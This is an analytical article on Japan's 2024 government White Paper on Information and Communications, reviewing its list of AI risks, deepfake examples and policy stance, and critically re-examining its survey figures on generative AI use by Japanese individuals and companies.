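# Japan's 2024 White Paper on Information and Communications and its survey of generative AI use

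## What the 2024 white paper is and what it says about AI and its risks

The *White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* is a yearly government report on telecommunications, broadcasting, postal services and digital technology. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC, in Japanese Somusho) writes it to improve public understanding of the field and of government policy, according to the ministry's press release for the 2024 edition, *Publication of "2024 Report on the Current State of Information and Communications"* (2024). That edition, the 52nd, came out on 5 July 2024 and is called the Reiwa 6 edition in Japan, after the year in the Japanese calendar. The ministry counts editions from 1973, while Japan Post dates the first white paper to 12 March 1974, after it had gone through the cabinet. The dates are consistent because the first white paper was the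 report for fiscal 1973, which ran from April 1973 to March 1974.

The English version of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024) is about 250 pages long. It opens with a feature on the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024, which knocked out 839 mobile base stations, according to the ministry's *Overview of the 2024 White Paper on Information and Communications*, a summary by its Economic Research Office. Another feature, "Living in Harmony with Evolving Digital Technologies", runs from page 33 to page 85 and contains most of the material on AI. Chapter 3 covers the history of the technology, Chapter 4 its problems and what governments are doing about them, Chapter 5 its use by people and companies, and Chapter 6 the ministry's plans. The rest of the white paper, nearly two thirds of it, is market data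 and a review of the ministry's policies.

The figures on AI use in Chapter 5 come from separate surveys of individuals and companies. The survey of individuals produced the much-quoted finding that 9.1% of Japanese respondents had ever used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or program code on request, such as ChatGPT). The ministry names each survey after the fiscal year in which it ran, so the survey it ran in January and February 2024 and reported in the 2024 edition is the fiscal 2023 survey. The fiscal 2024 survey appears in the 2025 edition, and the fiscal 2025 survey in the 2026 edition.

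### Fifteen risks

The white paper takes its list of AI risks from an appendix to the AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidelines that the ministry issued with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry on 19 April 2024, eleven weeks before the white paper. Chapter 4 reprints the list as a table of eight risks that came with earlier kinds of AI and seven that generative AI has made apparent.

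| Risk | Example or explanation |
|---|---|
| **Earlier AI** | |
| Biased or discriminatory output | An IT company's recruitment system discriminated against women |
| Filter bubbles and echo chambers | Recommendations on social networks divide society |
| Loss of diversity | Opinions converge if everyone uses the same model in the same way |
| Improper use of personal data | Opaque or political use of the data |
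| Harm to life, body and property | Ethical bias when a medical system decides which patients come first |
| Data poisoning | Attackers slip bad data into training or operation |
| Black-box judgments | People demand reasons that the system cannot supply |
| Energy use | More computing means more data centres and more electricity |
| **Generative AI** | |
| Misuse | Fraud |
| Leaks of confidential information | Data typed into a prompt comes out in an answer |
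| Factual errors | False statements presented as fact led to a lawsuit |
| Blind trust in false information | Deepfakes in various countries |
| Copyright | Unsettled handling of intellectual property |
| Professional qualifications | AI does work that the law reserves for licence holders |
| Reproduction of bias | Answers carry on prejudices in existing information |

The ministry lists the risks without ranking them or estimating how likely any of them is, so the table does not show that, say, leaks are a bigger danger than bias. The English edition also seems to contain a mistake. Its first example of harm to life, body and property is corrupted training data that degrades performance, described in nearly the same words as the entry on data poisoning.

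The ministry uses the word "hallucination" for the factual errors in the table, in which a generative model presents a false statement as convincingly as a true one. It writes that technical remedies are under study but cannot suppress the problem entirely, so users should check the output against other sources. The ministry gives only one example, the lawsuit in the table against an AI developer and provider, and does not name either party.

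Personal or confidential information can leak through a prompt when someone types it into the system and the system later includes it in an answer. The ministry describes this as a concern but cites no case of it. Companies surveyed reported the same concern, along with concerns about copyright.

Bias appears in both halves of the table but arises differently in each. The recruitment system made unfair decisions about applicants because of a defect in its machine learning. A generative model composes its answers from existing information, including any prejudices it contains. If readers accept those answers uncritically, the prejudice persists and may grow. Here too, the ministry explains how the harm could arise but gives no example.

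### Deepfakes

The ministry gives more evidence for deepfakes than for any other risk. The word, a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", means sound, pictures or video that AI has synthesised to show people saying or doing things they never said or did. The ministry lists nine deepfake incidents between February 2021 and January 2024.

Three of them are Japanese. After a strong earthquake in February 2021, a doctored picture appeared to show the chief cabinet secretary, Kato Katsunobu, smiling at a press conference. Fake images of flooded houses in Shizuoka spread during a typhoon in September 2022, and a fake video in November 2023 showed Prime Minister Kishida Fumio making sexual remarks. Three come from the United States: a fake picture of Donald Trump under arrest (March 2023), a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly lowered the Dow Jones Industrial Average by more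 than 100 points (May 2023), and a phone call imitating President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary (January 2024). The others are a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukraine's army to surrender, fake videos from Argentina's presidential election, and a video with false claims about the private life of Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen.

The list is weaker evidence about generative AI than its heading suggests. The heading describes all nine items as deepfakes made with generative AI, but the ministry mentions AI in only two entries, the picture of Trump and the Argentine videos, and adds "allegedly" for the videos. The white paper's main text also attributes the Kishida video to generative AI and cites the Biden call as another example. But the picture of Kato dates from 21 months before ChatGPT came out, and the ministry describes it only as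 doctored.

The same passage includes cases that did not need AI. After the Noto earthquake, people passed off real footage of the 2011 tsunami and of a 2021 landslide as new, and in 2020 a rumour linking COVID-19 to 5G signals led people to destroy mobile base stations. The passage's examples therefore support only the broader claim that false pictures and stories spread quickly during disasters and elections, and that some do real damage.

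The ministry cites a news report that phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, rose by an estimated 1,265% in the twelve months after ChatGPT's release. It links this increase to illicit chatbots such as "FraudGPT". The same caution applies here, because the timing fits that explanation but doesn't show how many of the emails chatbots wrote.

The ministry is more sceptical about remedies. It describes a tool from Japan's National Institute of Informatics that judges whether AI generated the face in an image, but concedes in a footnote that detection may never be reliable. It cites OpenAI's own text detector, which recognised 26% of AI-written documents, wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and is no longer in service. The ministry expects that generators and detectors will probably improve in competition with each other. This is an argument for another approach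 it describes, Originator Profile, a technology that attaches the publisher's identity to an article or advertisement so that readers can see its source.

### The case for Japanese language models

The ministry also sees dependence on foreign technology as a problem. American companies lead the development of large language models, the systems behind text generators like ChatGPT, and much of that work is not public. Users in Japan therefore cannot see how these models were built or what data went into them, and the ministry fears rights infringement and information leaks. It concludes that Japan needs its own models, built with methods and data that people can examine.

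The Japanese models the white paper describes were small. Most had between 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 540 billion for Google's PaLM. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research body, had trained a model of 40 billion parameters on 350 gigabytes of Japanese web text by July 2023. The ministry says the model was no match for ChatGPT, though it could hold a conversation in Japanese.

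Transparency is a reason to want open models, but developers in any country can publish their data and methods or keep them secret, so this argument doesn't explain why the models should be Japanese. The case for Japanese models also depends on industrial policy, as the ministry makes explicit in Chapter 6. It draws on an interview with Kawahara Yoshihiro, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, to suggest that know-how from Japanese models could transfer to Southeast Asian languages, where data are scarce, and that Japan could earn licence fees from foreign companies.

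### The policy answers

Despite these risks, the ministry does not recommend holding AI back. It adopts the guidelines' position that risks "should not immediately hinder the development, provision, or use of AI". Companies should recognise the risks, decide how much risk they can tolerate, weigh the risks against the benefits and go ahead. The word "immediately" leaves room for restraint in particular cases, but the ministry does not say what would justify it.

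That position fits Japan's preference for soft law, rules that companies follow voluntarily. In Chapter 4 the ministry compares this approach with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI uses into four levels of risk, bans those in the highest level and allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover. The Japanese guidelines carry no penalties. The ministry attributes the difference to cultural and social norms that give Japan its own view of AI, but offers no evidence for this. It also describes the AI Safety Institute, which was founded on 14 February 2024 and studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, and the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began under Japan's chairmanship in 2023. The Hiroshima process has produced international principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

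Chapter 6 turns to what the government should do next, and the ministry groups its answers under four heads:

- **Industry and social problems:** more computing power and better Japanese training data, digital services for shrinking regions, and fairer markets where a few large technology companies dominate.
- **Information and skills:** measures against false information, better public literacy, and training for workers and managers. A law of May 2024 already obliges large platforms to respond faster to requests for deletion.
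- **Networks:** faster communications that use less power, including those that self-driving vehicles will need.
- **Rules:** wider use of the guidelines, further study of regulation, and international cooperation.

Only parts of this programme address the fifteen risks. The most specific measures are against false information. The programme addresses energy use through more efficient networks, and for bias and leaks it relies largely on companies following the guidelines.

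The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) reports a March 2025 revision of the guidelines and a new law to promote AI research and use. The law has been fully in force since September 2025, according to the minister's preface to the 2026 edition, *令和 8 年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026). The preface also lists lost jobs and excessive dependence on AI among the risks, neither of which has a row in the 2024 table.

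### General AI and loss of control

The ministry mentions artificial general intelligence in one sentence of Chapter 6's opening paragraph, describing it as AI that teaches itself and copes with varied situations. In the next sentence, it reports that some people predict a singularity, with AI surpassing human capabilities by 2045 or even earlier. The ministry presents both ideas as things people say, without naming sources, and draws no conclusions from them in the rest of the chapter.

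Chapters 4 and 6 do not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest Chapter 4 comes is a paragraph on the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The ministry mentions existential risks and the summit's aim of preventing "Severe and Catastrophic Harm" before turning to the declarations that governments adopted.

Chapter 6 ends with a column on over-reliance. It borrows the philosopher Ivan Illich's idea of a "second watershed", a point past which people serve their tools and lose their freedom. The ministry gives the example of a passenger in a fully autonomous car who feels like cargo. Here people give up control through habit and convenience, and the machine does nothing against their wishes. A chart by Kawahara in the same column even counts autonomy among the signs of healthy progress in AI.

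### What the public worries about

The ministry has since asked the public about these risks. Its *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) compares answers from the fiscal 2024 survey, which was used in the 2025 edition, with those from fiscal 2025. Respondents judged whether each of eleven items was a risk, and could answer "don't know". All eleven have a counterpart in the guidelines' table. The list does not include loss of control, so the survey did not measure whether people fear it.

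In fiscal 2025 the top concern in Japan, the United States, Germany and China was mistaking fakes for the real thing. Concern in Japan also rose on all ten items the ministry asked about in both years. Four of those items show why it rose. The last two columns of the table exclude people who answered "don't know".

| Risk | Concerned, fiscal 2024 | Concerned, fiscal 2025 | Don't know, 2024 → 2025 | Concerned among those with an opinion, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
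|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking fakes for real | 62.2% | 74.9% | 20.5% → 9.9% | 78% | 83% |
| AI judgments that harm life or property | 61.7% | 73.2% | 20.4% → 10.5% | 78% | 82% |
| Criminal use | 64.5% | 71.5% | 20.6% → 11.6% | 81% | 81% |
| Leaks of what users type in | 64.0% | 65.0% | 21.8% → 12.5% | 82% | 74% |

Much of the increase came from fewer people answering "don't know". Among those with an opinion, worry about fakes and harmful judgments grew, worry about criminal use did not change, and worry about leaks fell. Leaks went from the second-highest concern in fiscal 2024 to the lowest. Perhaps people who have started using these tools are more relaxed about what they type into them, though the chart does not separate users from non-users. The ministry suggests that awareness of risk may be spreading along with use, which fits the fall in "don't know" answers better than the answers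 on leaks.

The ministry notes that the two surveys covered different ages, since the fiscal 2025 survey was the first to include people aged 15 to 19. They made up 206 of the 1,236 Japanese respondents, according to the ministry's summary of the edition, *令和８年版情報通信白書 （概要）* (2026). That is too few to explain the result on fakes, because even if every teenager had been worried and adults had answered as they did a year earlier, the total would have reached only about 68.5%. The one-point rise on leaks, however, could be due to chance alone.

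The ministry asked Yamaguchi Shinichi, a professor at the International University of Japan, to comment on fakes. He thinks public knowledge of generative AI has lagged far behind its spread. He expects people to find it increasingly hard to recognise AI-made pictures and video, and thinks AI will probably be the only reliable way to detect them. Two years earlier, the ministry had doubted that AI detectors would work.

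## The survey of individuals and how far its 9.1% can be relied on

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked people in five countries whether they had ever used generative AI. Japan had the lowest share who had, at 9.1%, and Germany had the next lowest, at 34.6%. In China, more than half of the respondents had used it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes.

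| Country | Respondents | Ever used generative AI | People | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 520 | 56.3% | 293 | ±4.3 points |
| United States | 520 | 46.3% | 241 | ±4.3 points |
| United Kingdom | 520 | 39.8% | 207 | ±4.2 points |
| Germany | 520 | 34.6% | 180 | ±4.1 points |
| Japan | 1,030 | 9.1% | 94 | ±1.8 points |

### Who answered

NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, a Japanese consultancy, ran the survey and subcontracted part of the work to Macromill, a market research company. According to the consultancy's report to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Macromill surveyed its online panel by web questionnaire between 24 January and 19 February 2024. The panel is made up of people who have signed up to answer surveys. It is not a random sample of the population, and people outside it could not take part.

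The researchers set quotas for respondents by sex and age. In Japan they surveyed 103 men and 103 women in each of five age groups: the 20s, 30s, 40s, 50s, and 60 and over. In each of the other countries they surveyed 52 men and 52 women per age group.

The white paper gives inconsistent sample sizes for the survey. In the English appendix, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, Somusho) writes that it collected 1,000 answers in each country, but the table directly below shows 1,030 for Japan and 520 for each of the others. The Japanese original, *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), has the same sentence, so the translators did not introduce the mistake. The consultancy's report confirms that the table is right, since it lists targets of 1,000 answers in Japan and 500 in each other country.

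The next entry in the appendix describes a different survey of individuals, which could be mistaken for the source of the 9.1% because it has the same sample sizes. That survey ran from December 2023 to January 2024 and left out the United Kingdom.

The upper age limit is unclear. The consultancy describes its respondents as people in their 20s to 60s, but the top age group in both its table and the ministry's is "60 and over". Either way, the survey had no teenagers and few or no people over 70.

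### What the question measured

The question was "Have you ever used the following services?" Generative AI was one item in a list that, going by the appendix, also included the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), digital twins (virtual copies of real objects), NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), smart speakers and fully self-driving cars.

The 9.1% therefore combines people who were using generative AI with people who had tried it and stopped. Someone who asked ChatGPT a single question in 2023 counts the same as someone who used it every day. The share of current users was at most 9.1% and probably lower, but Chapter 5 does not separate the two groups. It also gives the result only by country, not by age.

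One label in the English chart is wrong, which makes this harder to follow. It describes the other 90.9% as "Not in use (including one in the past)", which sounds as if it includes people who used generative AI in the past but stopped. The Japanese chart describes the same group as people who have never used it. The Japanese label must be correct, since the 9.1% already includes former users and the two groups add up to 100%.

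### Reasons for not using it

The ministry asked the non-users why they did not use generative AI. In all five countries, many answered that they did not know how to use it or did not need it in their lives. Few chose worries about leaks, security and safety. The chart has bars for nine possible reasons but no printed values, so only this rough order can be safely quoted.

The people giving these reasons were also a very different group in each country. In Japan they were nearly everyone, about 936 of 1,030 respondents, while in China they were the minority who had not yet tried the technology, about 227 of 520.

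Many Japanese people did worry about the risks, but those who do not know how to use a tool, or see no use for it, have little reason to weigh its security. At about the same time, JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes the digital economy, ran a web survey, *デジタル社会における消費者意識調査2024* (2024). It found that 42.4% of respondents were anxious about companies' AI services spreading false information, and 27.4% about AI training on their personal data without permission. Among people who knew of generative AI but had never used it, 27.8% found it vaguely frightening.

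### Stated interest

The ministry also asked about future use of generative AI in daily life and entertainment. For searching, 8.3% of Japanese respondents already used it, 34.1% definitely wanted to, and 37.0% would consider it under certain conditions. The ministry interprets the sum of the last two groups as latent demand. This sum ranged from 62.0% for chatting with an AI to 71.1% for searching and for summarising or translating.

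Much of this interest is tentative. For all eight purposes in the chart, the most common answer was that people would consider using generative AI under certain conditions. That answer doesn't specify the conditions or commit the respondent to anything. The share who definitely wanted to use it ranged from 22.0% for making pictures and video to 34.1% for searching.

The 8.3% is also problematic because the ministry presents these answers as being about generative AI, while the consultancy's list of questions shows that respondents were asked about "generative AI or AI". Some of them may have had an ordinary search engine or a voice assistant in mind. There is some reason to suspect this, since about 85 people said they already used it for searching, nearly as many as the 94 who had ever used generative AI for anything.

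### What chance can explain

A sample never matches the population exactly. The margin of error gives the range within which chance alone could move a result, and for a percentage it depends on the share *p* who gave an answer and the number of respondents *n*:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If researchers drew many random samples and worked out a range from each, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true figure. For Japan, the formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.091 × 0.909 / 1,030), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the range is 7.3% to 10.9%. For the United States, the margin is 4.3 points and the range is 42.0% to 50.6%.

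Chance can't explain the gap between Japan and the other countries. The smallest gap, with Germany, is 25.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The order of the other countries is less certain. The United Kingdom was 5.2 points ahead of Germany, but the margin of error is 5.9 points, so the two could be level.

### What the margin of error leaves out

The formula assumes a random sample, which an online panel is not. It does not account for the possibility that the panel's members don't represent the population, and a larger panel of the same kind would have the same problem. The ministry warns in the appendix that the number of registered monitors may be small in some countries or age groups, and that this may have biased the answers.

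Japanese and American panels can also be unrepresentative in different ways. If people in one country join mainly for small rewards and people in the other join because they enjoy new technology, part of the difference between their answers comes from recruitment. The ministry does not compare the panels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The quotas distort the result too, but here it is possible to estimate by how much. Giving each age group equal weight makes young adults count for more than they should in an old country like Japan, and young adults use generative AI most. JIPDEC's figures by age and sex show how steep the difference was in February 2024:

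| Age | Men who had used it | Women who had used it |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 40% | 23% |
| 30s | 35% | 17% |
| 40s | 26% | 11% |
| 50s | 18% | 8% |
| 60s | 13% | 10% |
| 70s | 15% | 6% |

JIPDEC's overall result was 18.2%. Its figures give 20.2% under the ministry's quotas, which weight each age group up to the 60s equally and include nobody older. The reverse correction would lower the ministry's 9.1% to about 8%.

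A web survey also misses people who are not online, but this matters little for Japanese adults under 70. In December 2024, interviewers for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications took questionnaires to the homes of 1,800 people aged 13 to 79 and found that at least 93% of every age group from the 20s to the 60s used a smartphone. Counting everyone in these groups without a smartphone as a non-user of generative AI would lower the 9.1% by only about 0.2 points. Among people in their 70s, only 75.8% used a smartphone, so a figure for the whole adult population would need to include this age group.

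Both corrections make Japan's figure slightly lower. Yet other surveys in Japan found more users.

### Other Japanese surveys from 2024

JIPDEC's survey is the closest comparison because it began on 26 February 2024, a week after the ministry's ended. Two others came later in the year. Okubo Toshihiro, an economist at Keio University, and the think tank NIRA surveyed workers for *第1回デジタル経済・社会に関する就業者実態調査(速報)* (大久保, 2024). Consultants at Nomura Research Institute surveyed the general public and published the results in *アンケートから見る日本人のAI受容度と将来的なAI浸透の展望* (Ito and Katayose; 伊藤 and 片寄, 2025).

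| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | January–February | 1,030 aged 20 and over | Ever used | 9.1% |
| JIPDEC | February | 1,449 aged 18–79 | Ever used in private life | 18.2% |
| Okubo | May–June | 10,670, nearly all in work | Used at work in one week of May | 3.4% |
| Ito and Katayose | October | 2,073 aged 15–69 | Ever used | 28% |

JIPDEC found twice the share of users that the ministry did, although it asked only about private use, which should have lowered its figure. The margin of error on the difference is under three percentage points, so chance can't account for a gap of nine. Age doesn't explain the gap either, since the ministry's age quotas would widen it.

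The wording may be part of the reason. JIPDEC's question put "artificial intelligence" in brackets after "generative AI", which could have led some people to count other kinds of AI. The ministry listed generative AI with digital twins and NFTs, and a respondent who found the terms unfamiliar might answer "no" to all of them. The two surveys may also have reached different kinds of people. The published results don't show which of these mattered most.

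Ito and Katayose worded their question more clearly, naming ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and weighted the answers to match the population by age and sex. Their 28% consists of 9% who used generative AI daily and 19% who had tried it but did not use it daily. With the ministry's age groups, the total would be about 26%. The ministry found a similar 26.7% in its next survey and 58.8% the year after, according to 総務省's *個人におけるAI利用*, a chapter of the 2026 edition.

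The surveys roughly agree on generative AI use after the white paper came out but disagree on use before it. Between February and October 2024, use rose from about 20% to 26% if JIPDEC was right, and nearly tripled if the ministry was. The steeper rise is conceivable, since use then more than doubled in a year. But one survey found 9% and another 18% in the same month, so it is safer to treat 9.1% as the low end of a range than as the share of Japanese people who had tried generative AI.

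Okubo's 3.4% is compatible with either estimate, and it is not evidence that use fell after February. He asked workers which of 19 digital tools they had used on the job in the week of 13 to 19 May, a much narrower test than whether they had ever used one. The figure also appears in a paragraph about remote workers, so it is unclear whether it refers to all workers or only to them.

None of these surveys used a random sample. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications does run a yearly postal survey of households picked at random from the resident register. Its 2026 plan for that survey is to write to about 40,600 households and ask internet users whether they have used a generative AI service in the past year. Random selection avoids the bias that comes from people choosing to join a panel, but the results can still be biased by who replies. In 2024, only 38.0% of the households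 that received the questionnaire returned a usable answer. The results should also be compared cautiously with the 9.1%, because the question covers only one year and leaves out people who are not online.

### The foreign figures

The ministry's other results give reason to doubt the foreign percentages. The same respondents were also asked about the metaverse and self-driving cars. The last column of the table shows those who said they already used their own fully self-driving car for commuting, shopping or driving their family around.

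| Country | Ever used generative AI | Ever used the metaverse | Already use a fully self-driving private car |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 56.3% | 35.6% | 20.0% |
| United States | 46.3% | 38.7% | 25.4% |
| United Kingdom | 39.8% | 26.2% | 11.3% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 6.1% | 2.3% |

The question described these cars as able to drive with no driver present. Nobody could buy one in early 2024, though driverless taxis, which the question didn't cover, ran in a few American and Chinese cities. About 132 of the 520 American respondents still said they already used such a private car, perhaps because they were thinking of cruise control or other driver assistance, or because they clicked through without reading. A quarter of the American sample therefore gave an answer that could not be true, compared with about one in forty in Japan.

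For the metaverse, the other countries' shares were 3.6 to 6.3 times Japan's, almost the same as the 3.8 to 6.2 times for generative AI. Japanese people may really have been slower to take up both, but the answers about cars suggest that respondents abroad were also readier to say yes.

South Korea was not among the five countries, but a government survey there in 2024 allows a comparison. *1 in 4 Citizens Use Generative AI, Paid Users Increase 7-Fold* (Financial News, 2025) reports that 24.0% of the 4,420 people surveyed, who were aged 15 to 69 and went online at least once a day, had tried generative AI. That is far below the ministry's figures for China and the United States, and close to what Ito and Katayose found in Japan. It shows that a highly connected country could have a much lower figure than the ministry's foreign samples, though it proves nothing about Americans or Germans.

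If everyone who claimed to have a self-driving car also falsely claimed to have used generative AI, removing them from the count of users would leave, by a rough calculation, 36.3% in China, 28.5% in the United Kingdom, 24.0% in Germany and 20.9% in the United States. Each is still more than twice Japan's 9.1%. But if JIPDEC's answers are more accurate for Japan, the Japanese figure on the same age quotas is 20.2%, almost equal to the adjusted United States figure.

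That combines the worst assumption about the foreign samples with the higher of the two Japanese estimates, so Japan probably trailed the other four countries in early 2024. The claim that Americans were five times as likely as Japanese people to have used generative AI is much weaker, because the Japanese figure looks low and the American one looks high.

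## The survey of companies and what its percentages count

Companies in Japan also trailed those abroad in early 2024. In a separate survey, 42.7% of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, about half the share in the United States, Germany and China. Jiji Press' *生成AI、企業の47%利用 欧米と開き* (2024) gives 46.8% as the share of companies using generative AI for internal work, but that figure covers only its use for emails, minutes and other documents. It also appears to exclude all companies that had no policy of using the technology.

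### Who answered for the companies

NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, which surveyed individuals for the ministry, also surveyed companies. In January and February 2024, it collected 515 responses in Japan and 309 each in the United States, Germany and China, again using an online panel. It did not survey British companies.

Each answer came from one person. The Japanese appendix describes the respondents as panel members working at firms with ten or more employees and sets no minimum job rank, so someone with no part in management could answer for a whole company. The consultancy's report to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications breaks down respondents by position, but the white paper does not print this breakdown. The ministry's English appendix omits the employer requirement and says only that the respondents were chosen "without age bias", the same words it uses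 for surveys of the general public.

The appendix does not mention a limit of one answer per company either, so two colleagues could both have answered for the same firm. JIPDEC's *企業IT利活用動向調査2026 集計結果* (2026) is stricter, counting one answer per company and only from people of at least supervisor rank who work on IT strategy or information security.

Most companies in the sample are large. The ministry counts a company as large if it has at least 300 employees, or at least 100 in wholesale, retail and services. Large companies gave 70% of the Japanese answers and 93% of the Chinese ones.

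| Country | Answers | From large companies | Policy of active use | Policy of use in limited areas | Any policy of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 515 | 70% | 15.7% | 27.0% | 42.7% |
| United States | 309 | 75% | 46.3% | 32.4% | 78.7% |
| Germany | 309 | 69% | 30.1% | 50.5% | 80.6% |
| China | 309 | 93% | 71.2% | 23.9% | 95.1% |

Differences in company size explain little of the 52-point gap between Japan and China. In the following year's survey, large Japanese companies were 21.4 percentage points more likely than small ones to have a policy of using generative AI. If that was also true in early 2024, Japan's figure of 42.7% would rise by only about five points if its sample had China's share of large companies. The American and German samples had nearly the same mix of company sizes as Japan's.

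Company size matters more when someone quotes the Japanese figure on its own. In the following year's survey, 49.7% of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI. If large companies had made up one in ten respondents instead of seven in ten, the figure would have been about 36%. The survey also left out companies with fewer than ten employees.

### Policies of use

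The 42.7% is the share of companies that planned to use generative AI, either actively or in limited areas. Another 41.4% had no clear policy. The remaining 16% were companies that had banned it or whose respondent did not know the policy. Employees at a company with no clear policy may still have used ChatGPT every day.

In its English text, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications puts all three other countries at over 80%, but the American figures in its chart add up to 78.7%. The mistake arose in translation, because the Japanese text has "about 80% or more" (約8割以上), which is loose but defensible.

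The margin of error is under five points for each country, too small to explain the gap between Japan and the others. The foreign answers may be too high, though, as they seemed to be in the survey of individuals. In the company survey, 66.7% of American respondents said their firm had already introduced virtual spaces, such as the metaverse or digital twins, in product development, compared with 6.8% in Japan. It is hard to believe that two thirds of American companies with ten or more employees were doing this in early 2024. Perhaps some respondents took the question to include ordinary design software, or tended to say yes.

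### Use for emails, minutes and documents

The ministry also asked companies about their use of generative AI in particular kinds of work. The 46.8% figure is the share of Japanese companies using it to help write emails, minutes and other documents. It combines the 18.6% that already saw effects with the 28.2% that were still measuring them or found them unclear. Another 22.7% were running trials, so 69.5% were either using or testing it for this work.

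The white paper does not give the number of companies behind these percentages, but the ministry seems to have counted only those with a policy of using generative AI. In the United States, 37.4% used generative AI for this work and already saw effects. That cannot be a share of all 309 American answers, because 115 companies would be 37.2% and 116 would be 37.5%. It does fit 91 of the 243 American companies with a policy of use. The other percentages in the chart, in all four countries, also fit the number of companies with such a policy.

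| Country | Companies with a policy of use | Used it for this work | Including trials | Users as a share of all answers | Users who already saw effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 220 | 46.8% | 69.5% | 20% | 40% |
| United States | 243 | 84.7% | 95.0% | 67% | 44% |
| Germany | 249 | 72.7% | 94.0% | 59% | 47% |
| China | 294 | 84.4% | 97.7% | 80% | 32% |

On this reading, 46.8% means 103 of 220 companies, or 20% of all 515 Japanese responses. It is therefore not the share of Japanese companies using generative AI, even for this one kind of work. The true share was probably somewhat higher than 20%, because some companies without a policy must have used the technology too.

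The last column, which counts only companies already using generative AI for this work, is more favourable to Japan. About 40% of these companies in Japan saw effects, a little below the shares in the United States and Germany and above the share in China. The Japanese group had only 103 companies, so chance could account for each of those differences. Far fewer companies in Japan were using generative AI for this work, but the survey gives no good reason to think that those using it got less out of it than companies in the other countries.

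The ministry concludes that Japanese companies were proceeding cautiously, starting with internal work, while companies abroad had also begun to use generative AI in areas such as customer support.

### Expected benefits and worries

The ministry then asked Japanese respondents whether they agreed with nine statements about the effects of generative AI. For these statements, the percentages do match a base of all 515 answers.

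| Generative AI will... | Agree | Somewhat agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead to new ideas and innovation | 21.4% | 53.6% | 75.0% |
| Improve efficiency and ease staff shortages | 22.7% | 52.0% | 74.7% |
| Increase security risks such as leaks | 21.0% | 48.9% | 69.9% |
| Increase possible infringement of copyright and other rights | 20.4% | 49.5% | 69.9% |
| Increase possible unethical or biased output | 18.1% | 51.5% | 69.6% |
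| Require a new approach to staff development | 16.9% | 49.1% | 66.0% |
| Help expand the business and win customers | 19.6% | 45.8% | 65.4% |
| Leave companies that do not use it less competitive | 19.0% | 45.0% | 64.0% |
| Require layoffs or reassignments | 12.6% | 39.4% | 52.0% |

The table gives little support for the ministry's text, which singles out efficiency as the main benefit and leaks and infringement as the main worries. New ideas scored as high as efficiency, and biased output worried as many respondents as leaks did. Only layoffs and reassignments had a clearly different percentage.

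In addition, most of those who agreed chose only "somewhat agree". The scale had four answers and no "don't know", so people without a view had to pick a side, and "somewhat agree" was an easy choice. It is fair to say that about 70% expected the risk of leaks to grow, but the ministry did not ask here whether they thought the risk was serious or held back from using AI because of it.

### Early adopters

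Chapter 5 follows the survey with examples of organisations that were further ahead. Yokosuka City, south of Tokyo, began trialling ChatGPT across its whole administration in April 2023. It trained its staff, sent them a newsletter about ChatGPT, held a contest for the best uses and brought in an outside adviser. In August 2023 it launched a chatbot to answer other municipalities' questions about the project and a website where early adopters could share what they had learned. It later gave staff at its welfare desks an AI assistant for consultations.

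NTT Data, an IT company whose group includes the consultancy that ran the survey, adopted AI guidelines in 2019, set up a board of outside experts in 2021 and opened an AI governance office in April 2023. From July 2023 it used checklists to assess the risks of every domestic project involving AI or data. It was also using generative AI to develop software, mainly abroad, and the ministry mentions cases in which productivity tripled.

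These examples show how an organisation can introduce generative AI, but they are weak evidence of its benefits. The productivity claim comes from NTT Data's own website, and the ministry gives no figures for time or money saved in Yokosuka. The Aflac example may not involve generative AI at all, since the ministry describes a training program that uses speech recognition to check whether insurance agents say the right keywords to an avatar.

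### The 2025 and 2026 editions

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has repeated the question about policies twice. The figures in the table come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of its white paper.

| Companies with a policy of use | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 42.7% | 49.7% | 68.9% |
| – large companies | not given | 55.7% | 74.0% |
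| – small and medium-sized companies | not given | 34.3% | 58.1% |
| United States | 78.7% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| Germany | 80.6% | 76.4% | 82.2% |
| China | 95.1% | 92.8% | 95.4% |

Japan's first increase, of seven points, is doubtful because the ministry changed who could answer. According to the appendix to MIC's *令和7年版 情報通信白書* (2025), respondents in fiscal 2024 had to be managers who understood their company's overall strategy, at firms that had already started to digitalise. The appendix to the 2024 white paper contains no such conditions. Managers are more likely to know of a policy, and digitalising firms are more likely to have one, so the new rules alone could have raised the figure.

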